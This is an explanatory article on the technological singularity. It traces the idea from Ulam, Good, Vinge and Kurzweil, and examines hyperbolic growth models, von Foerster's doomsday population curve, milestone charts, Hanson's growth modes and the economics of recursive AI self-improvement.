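# The singularity as a model of technological and social change

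## What the singularity analogy claims

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that earlier patterns of history no longer hold. Most versions tie it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and some people who build AI now treat parts of it as a near-term prospect, often without using the word. The idea can serve as a simplified model of how technology develops and how society changes with it. But the word covers several separate claims. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, from exponential growth in technology to a shift to new forms of organisation.

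### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of modern computing. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam's report of the conversation is a one-sentence paraphrase that does not mention thinking machines. Its exact wording is not very reliable, because Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter about the draft, that he had written the obituary in haste.

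The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later writers often drop that proviso. Good also wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early. His argument has a gap, because a machine that can design a better one may still need longer for each new design, or gain less from it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea back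 to a 1959 paper by Good and to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human powers quickly and eventually take control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with the argument about superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued by analogy that change would be fast. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, humans can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and a superhuman mind would be faster still. Vinge thought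 von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would only get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil 2005), describes the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil based this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which people use the tools of one stage of technology to build the next. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He supported the claim with charts of milestones from the origin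 of life to the World Wide Web. He also expected people to merge with their machines, which sets him apart from Good and gives his version a much friendlier ending than Vinge's. He set the date of the singularity at 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that date rests largely on an extrapolation of computer hardware, combined with a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt society.

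### What the word borrows from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having an ordinary value. Kurzweil's example is 1/x, which grows past every limit as x shrinks towards zero. A quantity equal to 100 divided by the number of years left before a certain date grows over time in the same way. It is 1 a century before the date, 2 after fifty years, 4 after another twenty-five, and 8 after another twelve and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century and the formula reaches infinity on the date. This is hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time and stays finite at every date.

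Applied to society, the formula suggests that acceleration can continue only until a definite year. People get less and less time to adjust to each doubling, and the trend has to break by that year because nothing real becomes infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects otherwise. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the date as a time before which something missing from the equation must take over. The equation doesn't specify what that is, and growth levelling off at some ceiling would fit it as well as a transformed civilisation would.

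Kurzweil's own curves do not reach infinity at a finite date. He describes exponential growth, and in computing double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Ord shows that double exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil accordingly calls the term "singularity" a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a radical shift.

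Ulam's phrase also has a narrower technical meaning. In any neighbourhood of an *essential* singularity, however small, a function of a complex variable comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than simply going to infinity. Both men would have known this, and on that reading the remark is more about unpredictability than growth. Ulam did not elaborate, so this reading is a guess.

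The analogy comes from the physics of black holes. Vinge's column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In it he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and expected the world to pass beyond human understanding. In a black hole, the singularity is the centre itself. The event horizon, the surface from within which no light escapes, hides it from outside observers. Ruffini and Wheeler (1971), in *Introducing the black hole*, explained that no force can hold back a traveller who has crossed the horizon, and that the final collapse follows within a finite time.

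Applied to society, the horizon suggests that nobody can see past a certain point and that nobody can return from it. One of these claims can be true without the other. When a dam begins to fail, engineers may be unable to stop the flood but still able to map where the water will go. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because physicists can calculate the position of a horizon from the mass of the black hole, and nobody has a comparable calculation for the limits of social forecasting. The case for such a limit has to rest on an argument about minds.

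### Three schools and their disagreements

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained that people were conflating several theses about the singularity. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he separated three schools, each with a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
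| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will differ in kind | Predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
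| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress surges to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event-horizon school by making a prediction at all. The forecast also conflicts with the intelligence-explosion school, which expects progress to depart from that trend once machines do the research.

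A person can therefore accept one school and reject the others. For example, someone may believe that technology accelerates but doubt that machines will ever take over its design. According to AISafety.info, an introductory resource on AI risk, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a "slow takeoff", in which progress becomes extremely fast without a sudden jump. The economist Robin Hanson also expects very fast change eventually, but spread across many actors rather than driven by one system that improves itself.

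Machines could become superhuman without progress accelerating. Sandberg gives a simple case in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level. People are poor at noticing differences among machines much less intelligent than they are, so for a long time little seems to happen. Then the machines cross the fairly narrow range of human intelligence, and the change looks abrupt even though its pace has stayed the same.

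Some definitions rule out such combinations. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* requires an unprecedented break in history, AI comprehensively more intelligent than humans, a transition of at most about a decade, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. A definition like that makes it easy to mistakenly treat evidence for one element as evidence for all four. In Yudkowsky's stricter view, a thesis needs premises that lead to a conclusion, which a definition alone does not provide.

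### The present-day position

The philosopher Dan Williams has set out what many people in AI and AI safety now believe. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published that November, divides the view into three claims:

- Imminent recursive self-improvement: within a few years AI systems will probably do most of the work of building better AI systems, and the feedback will speed up progress dramatically.
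- Imminent superintelligence: the process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
- Imminent transformation: superintelligence will change the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade or with unprecedented economic growth.

The first two of Williams's three claims keep Good's argument almost intact. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell also traces *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, back to Good and Vinge, though the scenario spreads over a few years what Vinge thought might take hours. None of Williams's claims involves infinity or absolute unpredictability, so someone can believe all three and still publish detailed forecasts.

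Williams leans towards scepticism, but he points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and he thinks the best objections challenge only the speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than believers expect, superintelligence more uneven and the transformation more gradual, even if the claims are right about the direction. This is a fair point about what the sceptics have shown. But defending only the direction gives up the speed that makes the singularity a rival to ordinary accounts of technology. A feedback loop that takes many decades to change the world would look much like earlier industrial change.

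### The parts of the model

A full singularity model needs five parts. The first is the growth curve, which describes how fast capability rises and whether the rise continues, speeds up or levels off. The second is the engine, which is the cause of that growth. In Good's model, the engine is machines that design machines, and it works only if the gains from each round of design outweigh the growing difficulty of the next.

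The next part is a path from AI to the economy. Faster AI research does not by itself build factories, run clinical trials or persuade firms to reorganise, and any of these may be a bottleneck, a slow input that limits the whole however fast the others improve. Another path runs from technology to institutions such as courts, schools, armies and legislatures. Faster computers do not determine how a parliament will respond to them, though Kurzweil wrote that the singularity was already transforming every institution. The last part is a limit on prediction, including what becomes unpredictable and to whom.

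Of the founding texts, Good's concentrated on the engine, Kurzweil's on the curve and Vinge's on the limit. These texts gave much less attention to the two paths in the middle, although a model of social change depends most on them. They can also fail separately. AI could improve explosively inside a few laboratories while hospitals and ministries changed at their usual pace, in which case the model would describe AI correctly but not society.

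### What would make the model useful

One test is whether predictions come true, and the early record is mixed. Ulam recalled that von Neumann forecast events by extrapolating from his enormous knowledge of history. Most of his guesses about the Second World War were right, but the calamity he expected almost immediately after it never came. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

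Believers in the singularity have done better with recent forecasts of AI capability. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of prediction, put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI system reached that level in July 2025. A scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 has also held up well. These results support the growth curve, but they are not yet evidence for the model's largest claims, which are about the economy and institutions.

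The model should also contain a mechanism that people can check, because a curve can fit the past by luck and many curves fit the same points. Ord counts a hyperbolic model as successful if it predicts a large range of capabilities much better than equally simple alternatives and explains why they are rising so fast, even if it fails later. Sandberg puts less weight on the forecasts. He values such models because they require people to state their assumptions and show how the outcome shifts when an assumption changes. Vinge met this standard in one respect by describing what failure would look like. Hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

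The remaining test is whether the model leads to better decisions than its rivals. One rival is the "normal technology" view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and computers did, and want institutions that can absorb many kinds of shock. Officials who share that view can watch how AI spreads and correct mistakes along the way, while those who expect AI to start improving itself within a few years have to act beforehand, on less evidence, because there may be little time afterwards. Each policy does harm if the other view is right, so even a model that is probably wrong can deserve some weight in the decision.

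## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

One early numerical forecast of a singularity concerned human population rather than machines. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity in November 2026. The forecast failed, as that month has passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. However, the curve fit past population very well and stayed fairly close to the actual figures for three decades after the paper appeared.

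### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

If a population N grows by a fixed fraction a of itself each year, its speed of growth is

dN/dt = aN

and the solution is N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the starting size. The doubling time is 0.69/a, however large the population gets. At 1% a year the population doubles every 69 years, and after a century it is 2.7 times its starting size.

Now suppose that the growth rate rises with the population, so that a larger population also grows by a larger percentage:

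dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with k above zero

Dividing both sides by N^(1+k) and integrating gives

1/N^k = 1/N₀^k − kat

The right-hand side falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at t* = 1/(kaN₀^k). As 1/N^k approaches zero, N grows without bound, so t* is the date of the singularity. Every positive k, however small, gives such a date. A population that starts at N₀ = 1 and initially grows by 1% a year reaches infinity after 100 years if k is 1, and after 1,000 years if k is 0.1. If k is zero, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. Solving for N gives N = C/(t* − t)^(1/k), where C is a constant. When k is 1, the population is inversely proportional to the time left until t*.

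The outcome therefore depends on whether the exponent is above or below a threshold. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, criticizes economic models of AI for this sensitivity. In those models, an exponent slightly below one leads to ordinary finite growth, while one slightly above it sends output to infinity. The criticism is fair when a modeller simply assumes the exponent, but weaker when someone estimates it from data and finds it far from the threshold, as happened with human population.

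### Friday, 13 November 2026

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle and bacteria in a dish multiply quickly at first, then compete for food, and their numbers level off along an S-shaped logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought that human populations might grow differently because people communicate. People can form coalitions, until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature, so more people could mean better living conditions and faster growth.

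To test this, they gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. In the notation above, the exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a k of about 1.01, so the growth rate had been almost exactly proportional to the number of people. They also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Running the formula backwards gave sillier results. It put a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

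The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gives the date an error of five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026). Even with doomsday at the late end of that range, in 2032, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives far too many people for November 2026, about 33 billion.

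The table compares the original formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population from the formula | Real population | Yearly growth from the formula | Real yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1% |

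Accounts differ on when the formula failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. But the growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. As Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, world population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper appeared. The real population was ahead of the formula for a while, and when growth slowed, the formula took about twenty years to catch up. In 1994 the two populations nearly matched, but the formula's growth rate was already twice the real one, so a forecaster who tracked only population size would have noticed the change a generation late.

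### Why the fit broke

Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the 1960 paper with him, describes it as partly tongue-in-cheek. In Rocha's reading, von Foerster wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt, and that humanity should limit its own growth before scarcity did so. The 1960 paper supports this reading, since it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep births equal to deaths, and estimates that this would require roughly halving the birth rate.

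Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. No worldwide system for controlling births was ever built. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have children. China's legal limits on births applied to only about a fifth of humanity. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that by September 2026, fertility had probably fallen below the level at which each generation replaces itself.

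Economists have since proposed a more specific mechanism for the old curve, in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, credits the economist Michael Kremer with applying ideas about technology to population data in 1993, using figures that went back a million years. The last step stopped holding when parents who could afford to feed more children chose to have fewer. Machines did much of the work that extra people would once have done, but they could not invent better machines. World output kept growing after about 1960, but its growth rate stopped rising.

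AI might restore that link. If a company can buy computing power and use it to run AI systems that do research, it can turn money into more researchers without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Faster growth would pay for more AI researchers, whose discoveries could speed up growth further. The systems would need to be capable of research and cheap to copy, but not far more intelligent than people. Growth might still fail to accelerate if discoveries became harder to make too quickly, or if some other bottleneck got in the way.

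This argument explains both the long acceleration and its end, which a curve alone does not. It does not support the old date, because a loop that runs through computer chips would have different constants from one that ran through harvests and births, and nobody can estimate the new constants from two thousand years of population figures.

### Milestones from the Big Bang to the internet

Kurzweil's milestone charts plot each event against the time until the next one, and the gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. One of the charts relies on a list that Modis compiled, and he now thinks Kurzweil misused it.

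Modis merged fifteen timelines of important events, only twelve of them independent. One came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet, another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and a third, from a Nobel laureate, had no dates, so Modis added them. He looked for clusters among the 302 events in the timelines and turned these clusters into 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

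To turn the dates into a growth curve, he assumed that all milestones are about equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a gap of ten years therefore counts as ten times as much change as one followed by a gap of a hundred years. The values on the chart's vertical axis are calculated from the gaps between milestones, without any separate measurement of change.

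Korotayev (2018) showed in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that the trend Kurzweil called exponential is hyperbolic. He replaced the time to the next event with its inverse, the number of milestones per year, and the best fit was close to 2/(2029 − t), where t is the year. By this formula, milestones came about once a millennium in AD 29 and once a century in 1829. Korotayev then fitted a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had used none of Modis's sources, and got nearly the same curve, with a singularity in 2027. Both curves account for about 99.9% of the variation in the rate, and both dates are close to von Foerster's.

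Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, and that the agreement between their lists changed his mind. He also sees a link with population. During human history, the population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's milestones and the next, while the gaps between milestones shrank by a similar factor. That would make sense if larger populations produce breakthroughs sooner, but it cannot explain why the same curve fits the billions of years before there were any people.

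Modis himself raises the objection that people know more about recent events and consider them more important. An acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. This bias could explain the whole pattern. Suppose that historians remember about as many great events from between 10 and 100 years ago as from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and as many again from between 1,000 and 10,000. The frequency of remembered events then rises in inverse proportion to their distance from the present. This gives a hyperbola whose singularity is always close to the year in which someone draws up the list.

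This objection applies even though the two lists are independent, because both compilers looked back from around 2000. The agreement on the date is also weaker than it first appears. Panov put the singularity in 2004 using his own method, and the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko calculated 1981 from a similar series. A better test would compare lists from different centuries. If a chronicler's list from 1700 pointed to a singularity in the early eighteenth century, the acceleration would lie in the compiler's memory. Von Foerster's curve is much less open to this objection because it uses population figures, even if the early estimates are rough.

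### The S-curve alternative

Modis thinks that nothing grows exponentially for ever and that the milestones are following an S-curve. In logistic growth, the speed depends both on the growth already achieved and on the room left below a ceiling M:

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/M)

While N is small, the term in brackets is close to one and the curve is practically exponential. When N reaches 13% of the ceiling, the corresponding exponential is only 15% higher, and when N reaches half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. Someone who fits early data can therefore mistake one curve for the other, and by the time the difference is clear, the quantity may have only about a sevenfold increase left.

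Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the amount of change per milestone. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 milestones would have come every six days, and change would have become infinite less than a year later. This exponential reaches infinity on a date because its horizontal axis counts milestones rather than years, and the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor. The logistic curve put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078.

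In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis observed that none of the three milestones due by 2018 had appeared. He suggested that the one due around 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The daily or hourly milestones of the exponential version clearly did not happen. The rest of the test is subjective, because Modis decides what counts as a milestone. A historian could just as well place one in the early 2020s, when capable language models reached the public, which would fit neither curve.

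S-curves have also produced poor forecasts. In the same 2012 chapter, Modis put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of Americans and expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% for about a decade. More than 90% of Americans now use the internet, as do more than two-thirds of people worldwide. His two fits to world population differ even more. The data from 1900 to 2009 give a ceiling on the order of ten billion people, while the data since the time of Christ give 1.75 trillion by 2700. Modis attaches an error of up to 75% to the larger figure, which is far too small to cover the difference. Data from the early part of an S-curve are a poor guide to its ceiling, just as a hyperbola fitted before 1960 was a poor guide to how its growth would end.

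Kurzweil responds to the S-curve objection by arguing that new technologies take over when old ones level off, so a chain of S-curves can keep the overall trend going. Modis answers that such chains level off too. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves form one large S-curve. But his examples, like the stable elements, are finite by nature, so they do not establish that technology as a whole has a ceiling within reach.

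### Growth in steps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson also broke history into stages, but without assuming a ceiling. He fitted curves to estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over two million years. A hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%. A sum of four exponentials had an error of 1.8%. Hanson preferred a third curve with three exponentials, or "growth modes", and an extra parameter for how sharply each gives way to the next. Its error was 1.7%.

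| Growth mode | Doubling time of world product | When it begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Farming replaced hunting abruptly, which Hanson attributes to the two competing for land and labour. Industry took over more smoothly, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a further transition followed the same pattern, the world economy would double every week or two. Hanson regards this as only weak evidence that a faster mode might arrive within a century.

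The lower error of Hanson's models is less impressive than it looks, because both have eight adjustable numbers, against two or three for a hyperbola, and his data include the decades after growth stopped following the hyperbola. His forecast of the next growth mode is based on two earlier transitions, or three counting the growth of animal brains before humans. His preferred model also implied that growth would keep speeding up towards a doubling time of about six years, but world output has recently grown by about 3% a year, a doubling time of about 23 years.

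*A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, observes that the speed of the industrial era could come from continuous acceleration or from a fundamentally new mode of growth. The steady growth since 1960 breaks the pattern if growth follows a hyperbola, but it is normal if growth moves through a sequence of modes, in which case it gives little indication of when the next transition will come.

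Research on cities combines steps with a hyperbola. The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and their colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes. Wages, patents and similar outputs rose more than proportionally with population, typically as N to the power of about 1.15, so a city twice as large produced about 11% more per person. Roads and cables rose less than proportionally. They then assumed that a city spends its output on maintaining the people it has and on adding new ones:

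dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

Here Y₀N^β is the city's output, R is the yearly cost of maintaining one person and E is the cost of adding one. If β is below one, the population levels off. If β is above one and output exceeds maintenance costs, the population grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity on a specific date. In practice resources would run short first, and the city would stagnate or collapse unless a major innovation changed the constants and started a new growth curve.

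Each new curve begins with a larger population, so the next deadline comes sooner. Without upkeep, and with k at 0.15, the formula for t* gives a city ten times as large about 30% less time. Innovations must therefore arrive at ever shorter intervals. If the city grows by the same factor in every cycle, these intervals add up to a finite time, so innovation postpones the singularity but does not prevent it.

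The weak point is the assumption that a richer city uses its extra output to add people. It need not, just as richer families did not use theirs to have more children. The exponent also comes from comparing different cities, and a single city may not follow the same pattern as it grows. The model does explain why a series of innovations can feel like acceleration to people living through them, even though each one only keeps the previous growth curve from breaking down.

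### What a fitted date can establish

A hyperbolic trend has to break by the date it reaches infinity, and other knowledge can often show that it must break sooner. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America with very large families, grew by about 4% a year in the early twentieth century, close to the fastest growth on record for any human group. In von Foerster's formula, world population growth passes 4% a year in 2002. A reader in 1960 could therefore have concluded, without knowing anything about contraception or schooling, that world population would leave the curve by 2002.

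The arithmetic was equally consistent with famine, a stable population or a gradual decline. Korotayev treats the fitted date as a sign of an inflection point, after which change slows. He notes that population growth began to fall below the hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, and expects technology to slow in the same way. But population growth slowed because parents wanted fewer children, which is no reason for research to slow if machines can do it. To predict what follows hyperbolic growth, a forecaster has to know which part of the feedback loop behind it will weaken first.

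## When self-improvement would run away

The feedback loop behind population growth weakened when parents chose to have fewer children. Good's loop relies on machines instead of people, but it could still slow down if improvements become harder to find. Whether it runs away or dies out depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, and economists who study research have a formula for that.

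### Good's argument in steps

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes five steps:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses every human at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can.
4. Each new machine can improve on itself by at least as much as its designer did, and at least as quickly.
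5. Machine intelligence will therefore soon leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left out the fourth step, which the argument depends on most. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls part of it the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption and describes how it could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next machine, which allows only a 2.5% gain in the one after, and so on, every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but even an endless series of them never gets more than about 21% above the starting point.

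The proportionality thesis covers the size of each gain but not the time it takes. For the timing, Chalmers uses an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so the speed reaches infinity within four years. The argument's weak point is its assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

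*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) drops that assumption in a toy example. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, all the later doublings happen within eight months of the start. The tipping point comes when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

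### The returns formula

The economist Charles Jones proposed a general version of this model in 1995, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. With a suitable choice of units, it is

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, meaning how much research a given stock of computers can do, and R is the research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only about 50%. The exponent β is above zero if researchers find the easiest ideas first. If β is 0.5, doubling the level of the software cuts the growth that the same effort produces by about 30%.

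Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of computers stays fixed. Software that is twice as good then supplies twice the research effort, so R = A and

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. This is the hyperbolic growth of the population formula, with k equal to λ − β. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate keeps falling. Researchers usually state the condition for hyperbolic growth as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times the software doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the record of human research, but estimates from 2026 leave it unclear whether r is above or below 1.

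Each time A doubles, the formula multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β−λ). The table shows three cases with λ = 0.6. Its last two columns give times as multiples of the first doubling time.

| β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement | Time to a millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% as long | 7.5 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same | 10 | 20 |
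| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 17 | 64 |

In the first case, all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first one. If the first takes six months, the formula reaches infinity after about seven and a half years. With no duplication (λ = 1) and r still at 1.2, all the doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first.

Whether r is above or below the threshold makes less difference at first than the words "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement takes just under four years when r is 1.2 and a little over eight years when r is 0.8. The gap becomes very wide only later. A millionfold improvement takes less than six years when r is 1.2 and about 32 years when r is 0.8. People living through the first few years might find it hard to tell which case they were in.

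Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for Good's conclusion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue against Good that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs into a bottleneck.

Setting R equal to A also assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for one strong researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, the research output from each unit of computing power on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks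 that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks and do less on each. Each kind of progress has its own value of r, and the lower one determines whether an explosion happens, so there are two conditions to meet instead of one. An explosion does not require full automation, however, as long as the share of work that needs people shrinks fast enough.

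### Whether high returns can last

Before Chalmers turns to the proportionality thesis, he has to show how human-level machines would lead to somewhat more intelligent ones. He relies on "extendible" methods, meaning methods that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software may not be either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Current AI comes from machine learning, so this part of the argument has held up well. But it supports only the first steps beyond the human level. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers says that extendibility plays no role in the final stage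 of his argument, which depends on the proportionality thesis.

Chalmers's evidence for that thesis is thin. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to lead to a large difference in results, since Turing could design a computer and the average person designs nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers can avoid the second problem, because he allows the argument to run on any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. The first problem is more serious, because the fourth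 step has to hold over many rounds of improvement and one early success cannot show that it will.

Thorstad argues that the claim of sustained, accelerating growth is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and warier. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder whoever works on them. His main example from computing is that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

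In the chip example, companies needed about eighteen times the research effort to keep chips doubling every two years. Effort doubled a little over four times while the chips doubled more than twenty times, so r was about 5. Forethought gives similar figures for computer hardware, between 5 and 7, but warns that they may be too high. Although ideas became much harder to find, r was still far above 1, and progress did not run away because the chips were not doing the research.

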